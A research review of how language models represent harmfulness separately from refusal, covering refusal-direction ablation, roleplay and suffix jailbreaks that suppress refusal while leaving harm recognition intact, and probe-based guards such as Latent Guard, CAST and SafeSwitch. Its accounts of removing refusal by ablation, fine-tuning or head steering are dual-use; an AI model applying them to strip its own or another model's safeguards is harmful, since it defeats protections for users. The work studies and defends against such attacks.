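The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the corresponding difference between refused and accepted requests at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.1. But adding either one to harmless requests makes the models refuse them, so counting refusals can't show whether the directions do different things.

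Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. They described something a user wants to do and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. In their examples, the right answer for a harmful request (making a bomb) is "Certainly", an agreeable word, while the right answer for a harmless one (making a cake) is "No", which models often use to refuse.

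| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | None | No |
| Cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Bomb | None | Certainly |
| Bomb | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request for a cake recipe, but here it makes the model answer "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusing words couldn't do both. The simplest explanation is that adding the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, and the wording of the answer then depends on the question. A direction that tracked full stops wouldn't be expected to have this effect either, which largely answers the objection about punctuation.

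Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to answer "No" in both cases, including the bomb request, where "No" means that the request is harmless. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction triggers refusal words directly and generally doesn't change the model's judgement of harmfulness.

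The test is good evidence that the refusal direction isn't a harm signal, but weaker evidence that adding this direction leaves the harm signal intact. For the cake, an unchanged judgement and a push towards negative words both predict "No", so that case can't distinguish between them. For the bomb, the steered model gives the wrong answer, which doesn't show whether a correct judgement is still present.

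In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the paper, one reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing, because a model that truly refused would decline to answer at all. One of the researchers replied that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which may be as shallow as making certain words more likely. Without the forced choice, the researcher said, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No". It therefore isn't clear that the models have any general representation of declining, as opposed to a tendency to produce certain words.

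### Recognition that outlasts refusal

If the harm signal is separate from the decision to refuse, it should persist when refusal is suppressed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by scoring jailbreak prompts on how close their activations were to the harmful and refused clusters. The jailbreaks lowered the refusal score overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some types. Those jailbreaks seem to leave detection intact but stop it from causing a refusal. Other jailbreaks may well prevent the model from detecting the harm.

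They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models then complied, but the harmfulness signal barely changed. Llorente-Saguer found a similar result after ablation, in four families of models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts as well in the abliterated versions as in the ordinary chat versions, with AUCs within 0.003. Probes on the base models, which had not yet had chat training, did nearly as well, so the information a detector needs was present before refusal training.

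A probe can find information that the model no longer uses, as in the network that adds three numbers, so behavioural evidence is stronger here. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on judging whether actions were right or wrong hardly changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). Moral judgement isn't the same as recognising a harmful request, but this result suggests that a model can stop refusing without losing an assessment it can act on.

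The checkpoints also show that refusal developed much later than moral judgement in OLMo-3. The directions behind moral judgement formed during pretraining. Chat training then rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they remained stable. The refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that the same method finds in the base model, so chat training must have created most of it.

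The fine-tuning in these attacks rewarded compliance, which a model can learn without losing its ability to recognise harm. None of the attacks was designed to remove the harm signal. Training directly against the harmfulness direction would be a much harder test, and the description "robust to fine-tuning" shouldn't be applied to that case without evidence.

### Latent Guard against a dedicated guard model

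Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether a request's activation at the last instruction token lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. If the request looks harmful, the system can cut off the response, whatever the model would have done. An explicit detector and a new response thus replace the model's own link between recognizing harm and refusing.

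Latent Guard performed about as well overall as Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained specifically to classify unsafe content. The test prompts included plain harmful requests that models such as Qwen2 had answered, harmless requests that they had refused, and successful jailbreaks of three types: strings of text added to the end of a request, prompt templates that wrap around it, and attempts at persuasion. Latent Guard was notably better on persuasion and on the refused harmless requests. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had worked against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

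Size probably does not explain that gap, since Llama Guard 3 has about as many parameters as the models that Latent Guard reads. Llama Guard 3's training data may have contained few requests disguised this way. But accuracy on harmful prompts does not measure false alarms. The refused harmless requests provide some check on those, though comparing the two detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate would be a better one.

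Llorente-Saguer ran that kind of comparison on plain requests and found a very different ranking. The right-hand column shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
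| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

All five AUCs look respectable, but the share of harmful prompts caught ranges from under a third to nearly all. Latent Guard missed more than four in ten, which may be partly because Llorente-Saguer's main experiments used much smaller host models than Zhao and colleagues did. A dedicated guard model seems to do better on plainly worded requests, and the harmfulness signal helps most where the wording misleads the guard, so the 75% doesn't show that reading activations is better in general.

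*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a more elaborate detector of the same kind, which did better on jailbreaks. It computes a harm direction for every layer and classifies how a prompt's score changes from layer to layer. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 98.4 on jailbreaks, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model tested. These results are from benchmark prompts, not adaptive attacks.

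### More than one refusal direction

So far we have described refusal as having a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for other vectors with the same two properties. Adding more of such a vector makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The vectors they found generally controlled refusal better than the difference in means and had fewer side effects. For example, ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new vector lowered it to 56.7.

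They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The basis vectors b₁, b₂, and so on are at right angles to each other. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), then (3, 4) lies in the cone, but (3, −4) doesn't because it needs a negative multiple of b₂. Every direction in a cone has to control refusal, and researchers found cones of up to five dimensions.

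Wollschläger and colleagues also show that ablating one direction can change how much of another appears in later layers, even when the two are at right angles, because those layers combine their inputs non-linearly. They therefore use a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unchanged through all the layers. Even by this standard, they found more than one refusal direction. So Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1 doesn't by itself establish that harmfulness and refusal are independent.

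How much the extra directions complicate this account depends on what they do. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction causes refusals, and Aziz and colleagues almost eliminated refusals by ablating a harmfulness direction. A vector that detects harm could therefore meet both conditions of the search, as long as ablating it spared ordinary answers. A cone may well contain both detector directions and response directions. Steering the model with each axis of a cone in turn and asking it whether the request is harmful would distinguish them.

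Refusal directions vary partly with the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosine similarity between them was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The categories shared a core of features, and the remaining features mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a larger functional difference between categories in Gemma-2-9B, where ablating the features aligned with one category mainly reduced refusals in that category. For instance, the model's refusals of requests for harmful content look different from its refusals of questions about its own instructions.

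*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews this dispute and points out that a behaviour can be represented in many dimensions even if stopping it doesn't require removing all of them. That seems right, and it means a model can have several refusal directions even if removing one is enough to switch refusal off.

Harmfulness doesn't have a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across categories of risk, and more so than refusal directions do. A detector that uses a single averaged direction may therefore do poorly on categories whose directions differ from the average. However, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study, found that the directions for different kinds of harm changed largely together during training. This suggests that much of the change came from global shifts in the model's representations rather than from learning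 about each kind of harm separately.

### Two concepts or two stages of one computation

The more serious objection is that the two directions may differ only because they were read at different positions. Zhao and colleagues took both from the same kinds of request, a few tokens apart, and a model's activations change from token to token anyway. The model may have a single estimate of harm that is provisional at the end of the instruction and final by the end of the template. "Recognised but answered" would then describe a request whose estimated harm dropped between those two positions, so the model's assessment would have changed before it answered.

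The small cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions does not settle whether they represent separate features. Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from activations pooled over the prompt's tokens and another from the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. In four chat models, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3. But each separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the activations used to compute the other, with average AUCs of 0.98 and 0.94. Ablating the template-token direction hardly affected detection from the pooled activations. Llorente-Saguer concludes that such measurements do not determine whether there is one underlying feature or two.

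Reblitz-Richardson gives a reason to expect large angles between directions found at different tokens, whatever the directions represent. Activations vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the token just before the answer, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the request. A direction from the narrower space will tend to be nearly at right angles to one from the wider space.

The experiment with the cake and the bomb is the best evidence against treating the later direction as the final version of a harm estimate. If it were one, adding it should push the model towards saying that the request is harmful. Instead, it pushes the model towards "No", even for the bomb. So the later position has to carry something other than harm, and a decision to refuse is the obvious candidate. This result is still compatible with the two-stage view. Harmfulness at the end of the instruction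 could well be an input to the decision at the end of the template, which would also explain why adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals. The two directions would then be two stages of one computation with different content at each stage, as we should expect from a learned detector and response.

The reply is limited because a vector added early has more layers and tokens in which to influence a judgement than one added late, so a difference in timing can look like a difference in meaning. The comparison is fair only if both directions are added at the same tokens and layers, with similar strength. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters are also limited evidence for a general claim about language models.

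Reblitz-Richardson's experiments help with the first of these problems because they compare two directions at a single token. In OLMo-3, the direction for deciding whether to refuse and the direction for deciding whether to approve or disapprove of an action had a cosine of 0.10. Unrelated directions in such a narrow space could reach about 0.41. The two decisions therefore use different directions even at the same token, although one of them concerns moral approval rather than harmfulness itself.

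The most direct evidence on the link between harmfulness and refusal comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who took 42 pairs of matched requests, copied parts of the activations from one request to its partner, and measured how much of the difference in refusal carried over. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying all the directions that represent moral content, whereas moral judgement kept changing as the copied part grew. Refusal in this model evidently depends on the harm signal and little other moral content. But about three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral directions and is still unidentified.

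Other models gave different results. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, the test on Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive, and the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B writes before answering could change its decision to refuse or comply. A repair to the link between harmfulness and refusal in one model family may therefore not work in another. *HARC* (2026) attempts such a repair with a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

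## How roleplay prompts weaken the step from recognition to refusal

Roleplay jailbreaks need only text access. They leave the harmful request in plain words and surround it with an invented role and task. If the model then answers, the link between recognition and refusal has probably weakened. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared four open models' activations with and without roleplay to see where this happens.

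### Matched requests

Chowdhury and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. The counterpart keeps the topic, grammatical form and type of output but drops the harmful goal. For example, a request for a guide to breaking into a network might become a request for a guide to securing one. They put both versions into the same four roleplay prompts. Each prompt has a persona, a scenario around the request and closing instructions about the answer.

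The experiment used only requests that a model refused when asked plainly, because roleplay can only reverse a refusal that exists. These requests were then divided into those the model stopped refusing under roleplay and those it still refused. Harmful answers were counted separately, because a model that stops refusing may ramble or change the subject instead of helping.

### How much of the contrast survives

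For each group, they computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, once for plain requests (r) and once under roleplay (δ). The score is the share of the plain contrast that survives along its original direction:

score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

The score was computed at the tokens of the request and again at the template tokens that open the answer. Suppose the contrast at the request is r = (3, 4) for plain requests and (4, 2) under roleplay. The dot product is 20 and ‖r‖² is 25, so the score is 0.8. If the contrast at the start of the answer goes from (0, 10) to (3, 1) under roleplay, the score there is 10/100 = 0.1, because the contrast has shrunk to about a third of its length and turned away from its original direction.

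The scores in the table are averages over the last quarter of each model's layers. The request scores are for reversed refusals.

| Benchmark and model | Refusals, plain | Refusals, roleplay | Score at request | Score at answer start, refusal reversed | Score at answer start, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
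| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% | 10.4% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2-9B | 41.0% | 5.9% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 4.8% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench, Qwen3-14B | 69.8% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.09 | no cases |

Most of the contrast remains at the request whether or not the model goes on to refuse. The request scores were 0.74 to 0.85 when the model still refused, and about the same when it no longer did. At the start of the answer, the contrast is weak in both cases, but about two to three times weaker when the model no longer refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation.

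Some of the retained groups are tiny. For example, one roleplay prompt left Llama with only four refusals on AdvBench. But the gap remained when both groups used the same reference contrast and every prompt with fewer than 20 retained refusals was dropped. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where one roleplay prompt raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, and in smaller models with automatically generated roleplay prompts.

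A high score at the request is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request can't change the activations on it. This guarantees some of the score's survival under roleplay, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The harmful and harmless versions also contain different words, which roleplay leaves in place, so part of the contrast may reflect wording rather than a judgement of harm. Asking the models under roleplay whether the request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

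Both scores are also averages, so a score of 0.8 could mean that every request keeps 80% of its contrast, or that a fifth of the requests lose all of it and the rest lose none. A score of 0.1 at the start of the answer doesn't mean that a probe would fail there, because a small contrast can still be easy to read if the activations vary little around it.

The plain requests to Llama and Qwen also came with a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so this difference is probably not the main cause.

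### Putting the contrast back

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weakened contrast matters by adding the missing part back to the activations at one layer, on the answer's opening tokens. They left the prompt unchanged. In the example, the contrast at the start of the answer fell from (0, 10) to (3, 1), so the missing part is the vector (−3, 9).

At the best layer and strength, Llama again refused every request that roleplay had led it to answer, under all four prompts and on both benchmarks. Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused between 71% and 100% of such requests, depending on the prompt. Qwen3's results were uneven. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by about 100 percentage points under two prompts and by 0.2 points under a third.

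These figures show the edit at its best, because Chowdhury and colleagues computed the vectors from the same requests they tested and tried many layers and strengths. A strength of 1 would restore exactly what was missing, but the best results came from strengths of 1.5 to 3. A large enough push towards refusal might work regardless of why the model complied. So the experiment shows that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal under roleplay, but not that the missing contrast fully explains why refusal disappeared.

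Applying the opposite edit to plain harmful requests stopped up to 97% of refusals in Qwen2.5 but had little effect on Qwen3 with AdvBench. This edit was also strong enough to reverse the contrast rather than just remove it.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran a related experiment that used one set of requests to compute the edit and another to test it, and included harmless requests. They removed the persona from the prompt but kept the scenario and closing instructions. They then shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over two roleplay prompts and two separately edited layers.

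| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

Models in which the edit prevented more harmful answers also refused more harmless requests. The edit adds the same vector to every request, so it mostly strengthens refusal regardless of what the detector found. Training that ties refusal to recognition, as HARC attempts, would have to avoid this.

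Refusal counts alone slightly overstate how much the edit harms users. Under one of the roleplay prompts, 82% of Gemma's unedited answers to harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. After the edit, it refused nearly all of these requests, but more than 40% of its answers contained useful advice alongside the refusal.

### Why the parts of a prompt depend on each other

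Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of persona, scenario and closing instructions. Adding a scenario to a plain request raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only 5.4 percentage points across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. When the request already included the closing instructions, the same scenario raised the share by 39.4 points.

A refusal threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when some internal score is above 5, a plain harmful request scores 10, and each part of the prompt lowers the score by 3. One part lowers the score to 7, and the model still refuses. Two parts lower it to 4, and the model stops refusing, so adding a third changes little. This is consistent with another of their results, that the scenario and closing instructions reinforced each other without a persona but not with one. The threshold is only an illustration, and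 that last result is fragile because the judging model marked about one response in six as uncertain, and the worst possible errors in those labels could reverse it.

A model can also stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Two of the combinations had almost equal refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but the rate of harmful answers was 50.5% with one and 65.8% with the other.

### Heads and feed-forward modules in one model

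The component-level experiments locate the effect more precisely, but they cover only Llama-3.1-8B, one roleplay prompt and AdvBench requests. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same request with and without the roleplay prompt, then copied the outputs of chosen heads from the run without the prompt into the run with it, only at the tokens that open the answer.

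Copying three heads at layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 points and raised refusals by 62.8. For the closing instructions, an MLP at layer 10 had the largest effect, cutting harmful answers by 33.3 points, while three heads at layer 12 cut them by 29.5. Random groups of three heads did not reduce harmful answers unless they included one of the selected heads. Most of the 258 test requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the search, so the test is not fully independent.

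Each request here receives outputs from its own run without the scenario. For a harmless request, the model was probably going to help in that run anyway, which may explain why refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one point and the edit looks far more selective than the earlier one. A developer who could run every request without the scenario could instead check whether the model refuses it there. Also, only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests were useful before the edit, so there was little usefulness to lose.

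The function of these heads is still unclear. They responded strongly to whether the prompt asked the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it, but also to changes in wording between prompts that all asked for analysis. The MLP and the heads at layer 12 had a larger effect together than either alone. However, holding the heads at their original outputs didn't weaken the MLP's effect, so there is no sign that the MLP works through them. The experiments also don't show whether any of these components act through the contrast that the two scores measure.

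### Heads that continue a text and heads that resist

A language model learns to continue text before it learns to refuse requests, and the two behaviors can conflict. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a text-only jailbreak that exploits this conflict. They searched Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B for attention heads that affect whether the attack succeeds, then disabled those heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if disabling it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if disabling it made the attack succeed less often.

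Amplifying three safety heads fivefold in Llama-2 lowered attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These success rates are based on only the first 32 tokens of each answer, so harm that appears later would not count.

The next experiment used an idea from Zhao and colleagues, which is to ask the model a question that it must answer agreeably to show that it recognises a request as harmful. In Llama-2, silencing the safety heads cut recognition of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, silencing them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%, presumably because the model gave refusing answers even when a refusing answer meant that the request was harmless. The safety heads therefore seem to be part of detection in Llama-2 and part of the response in Qwen2.5.

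Their defence runs the model three times for each token: unchanged, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines the scores that the runs give to each possible next token:

z = z_base + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

With α at 1, a refusing word that scores 2, 4 and 1 in these runs gets a final score of 5, while a compliant word that scores 3, 2 and 4 gets a final score of 1. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, this steering cut attack success from 26% to 11% in Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5. It also lowered Qwen2.5's score for following instructions from 72.5 to 61.6, but a copy of the model trained to imitate the steered answers recovered nearly all of that loss.

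Deng and colleagues did not test roleplay, but their account agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' that a prompt can prevent refusal while leaving evidence of recognition in place, and that editing a few heads can restore refusal. Competition from the task may be part of the reason. Roleplay prompts also specify what kind of answer to produce, and Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that even an instruction to answer with a single letter competes with refusal. But the Llama-2 result is a reason not to apply this account to every model, because in that model the same kind of competition could weaken recognition itself.

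### How concentrated the link is

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial text at the end of a request suppresses the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction, and shifts their attention from the harmful instruction to the added text. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) tested several kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2 and Llama-3 and found that successful attacks suppressed certain heads, mostly in early layers, while others in the middle layers stayed active or became more active.

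When Yin and colleagues pushed eight of the vulnerable heads away from refusal on plain harmful requests, attack success in Llama-3 rose from about zero to 95%. Doing the same to 21 random heads raised it to only 4%. They interpret the surviving activity as a harm signal. However, they measured it along the refusal direction, and the active heads responded strongly to the jailbreak text itself, so some may be detecting a suspicious prompt rather than a harmful request.

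In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that turn recognition into refusal in three small models, and found a middle-layer head in each that helps activate later ones. Removing it weakened 10 of the 14 later heads tested. In Phi-4-mini, removing that head alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while removing ten heads across several layers left only 8. In Gemma-2-2B, even a broad intervention barely changed refusals. The smaller effect of removing one head doesn't contradict the Llama-3 result, because Yin and colleagues edited more heads and actively pushed them against refusal. But it suggests that strengthening a single head would be an unreliable repair.

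### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, recognition can fail to lead to refusal at more than one point. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests under roleplay prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues took their measurements before the reasoning began, so the scores can't show whether the model came closer to refusing while it reasoned.

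In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict refusal as reasoning models worked towards an answer. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. Silencing about 3% of the attention heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. A weak refusal signal before the reasoning seems to matter less, since *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the last layers suppress refusal words at the start of a reasoning model's output even when the model later recognises the risk and refuses.

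## Probes paired with a separately chosen response

Roleplay can stop a model from refusing a request even when its activations still carry most of the evidence of harm. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model to turn that evidence into a refusal can train a probe to detect it and choose what happens when the probe's score passes a threshold. The system may steer the model towards refusal, stop the output or have a larger model do a second check.

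### A condition vector and a refusal vector

Adding a refusal direction to every request also makes a model refuse harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solved this by making the steering depend on the request. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector c to decide whether to steer and a refusal vector v to do the steering:

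s = cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c

h′ = h + α·v if s passes the threshold, otherwise h′ = h

The projection is the part of h that lies along c. Suppose c is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (4, 7) has the projection (4.8, 6.4) and a cosine similarity of 0.992, while the harmless one at (0, 2) has a similarity of 0.8. But the harmless request at (2, 2) reaches 0.990, because cosine similarity ignores length. The score from the linear probe described earlier depends on length, and it was 8.0 for (4, 7) and 2.8 for (2, 2).

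Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the similarities are much smaller. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks the activations at layer 7 and steers when the similarity is below 0.048, because harmful prompts are less aligned with c than harmless ones at that layer. An automated search picks the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best sort the training prompts.

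The two vectors come from different data. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues paired 100 everyday instructions with typical openings of both refusals and compliant answers. Because both sides use the same instructions, the contrast can't come from harmful requests, as it can when researchers subtract harmless prompts from harmful ones. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless ones. This contrast may still mix harmfulness with the model's tendency to refuse.

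| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | With CAST | Harmless requests refused, before | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which had ordinary safety training, refused 76.2% of the same harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, so these figures provide little evidence about how often a model would refuse harmless requests that sound suspicious. The refusal rates also measure detection and response together. When Qwen failed to refuse, the condition may not have been triggered, or the refusal vector may have been too weak.

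Lee and colleagues then kept the refusal vector and changed the condition. They made condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and each increased refusals mainly in its own category. They could also join conditions with "or" and reverse the comparison so that a model answered only health questions and refused everything else. The reversed condition worked on topics absent from its training data, such as gambling, because the model refuses whatever doesn't resemble the permitted topic. It worked less well when the permitted topic resembled the others, as legal opinions did.

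Changing the response was just as simple, because subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it removed refusals in the chosen category. But rules interfered with each other when several ran at once. A rule that suppressed refusal in one category could weaken a rule that added it in another.

The condition's performance levelled off quickly with more data. Lee and colleagues suggest that it depends on how well the model already represents the concept more than on the amount of data. A developer can therefore replace this detector easily but may not be able to improve it much without changing the model.

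Later methods vary this design. *ALTSTEER* describes AlphaSteer as replacing the separate switch with a learned steering step that depends on the input and is constrained to leave harmless requests alone. *ALTSTEER* changes the response, combining steering towards refusal with steering towards a constructive alternative as the model writes.

### Predicting whether the model will comply

A harmful request needs no extra response if the model is going to refuse it anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built this into a system called SafeSwitch. It uses two small neural probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, the other the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies them:

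p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

SafeSwitch triggers its response when the product of its two probes' outputs exceeds 0.5. If the first probe outputs 0.9 and the second estimates the probability of compliance at 0.3, the product is 0.27 and SafeSwitch does nothing, since the model will probably refuse. If the probability of compliance is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch triggers the response.

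The harmfulness probe does best before the model starts writing, while the compliance probe improves once the model has written a few tokens. After three tokens, the combined detector reached an F1 score above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B. Before any tokens, it scored at least four points higher than a single probe that predicted unsafe answers directly. The compliance probe is fitted to one model's behaviour, so a developer who changes how readily the model refuses may have to retrain the probe.

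The response is a refusal head, a set of weights added to the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. It makes the words of a refusal more likely without changing the activations. Han and colleagues trained it on refusals that include an explanation. They tested it both when triggered by the probes and when switched on for every request. The harmful requests in the table come from SORRY-Bench, and the harmless ones are requests that a model might mistake for harmful.

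| Model | Harmful answered: original | Head always on | SafeSwitch | Harmless answered: original | Head always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 73.5% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 70.5% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 2.0% | 55.5% |

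The results with the head always on help divide SafeSwitch's remaining failures between detector and response. In Llama, the always-on head fails on 2.3% of harmful requests. If it works equally well when the probes switch it on, it accounts for at most 2.3 points of SafeSwitch's 6.6% failure rate, and requests the probes missed account for the other 4.2 or more. By the same calculation, misses make up at least 64% of the remaining failures in Llama and 90% in Ministral, so better probes would help more than a stronger head.

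That holds for requests like those in the training data. Han and colleagues also kept the probes and retrained only the head. Llama answered 6.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests when the head was trained on refusals from both SORRY-Bench and another benchmark, TrustLLM, and 29.6% when it was trained on refusals from TrustLLM alone. Since the probes were the same, the extra 23 points come from a response that didn't generalize well to unfamiliar requests.

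They also did the reverse, keeping the head and changing when the probes read the activations. Reading after the model had started writing gave better results on every benchmark than reading beforehand, though waiting for five tokens instead of three added little. So one can improve either part of SafeSwitch without changing the other, at least on fixed sets of requests.

### Good detectors and good steering vectors

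CAST and SafeSwitch don't need one direction to handle both detection and steering. Other work often assumes that a direction that detects a concept will also steer it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on detection and steering separately, using lists of 500 concepts, two sizes of Gemma 2 and 144 training examples per concept.

The detection test measures whether a method can distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including texts that use the same word in another sense. In the steering test, a language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is 1.5 for scores of 2, 1 and 2 but zero for scores of 2, 0 and 2. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the concept into answers that don't follow the instruction.

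The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the last result. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well as fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

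*AxBench* doesn't show that each concept has one direction for detection and a different one for steering, because it ranks methods, and prompting doesn't use a direction at all. Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction on both tasks together, and it was competitive at each. Sadeghi and Becker's finding that steering favours the difference in means more than probing does is more direct evidence for separate directions.

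Small training sets may explain why the difference in means had strong detection scores in *AxBench*, which may seem to conflict with their result. Fisher's formula requires estimating how thousands of coordinates vary, and the 144 examples there are too few to do this reliably, so the difference in means can detect better. Which detector is better can therefore depend on the amount of data.

The method in *Squish and Release* (Oh and Attie, 2026) separates detection from response less cleanly than its description, a fixed detector with a swappable vector, suggests. The "detector" is a range of layers into which Oh and Attie paste activations from another prompt, and they never measure how well it detects anything. In their largest test, 320 of the 383 supposed successes were partial answers that their own grading scheme counts as failures.

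### Stopping and escalating

A developer with a good probe can stop the output instead of steering the model. Unlike steering, stopping requires nothing further from the model, but it can't undo what the user has already read.

Stopping also does not change the activations that the probe reads. Steering is better when the user should still get an answer, such as a refusal with an explanation or safer advice.

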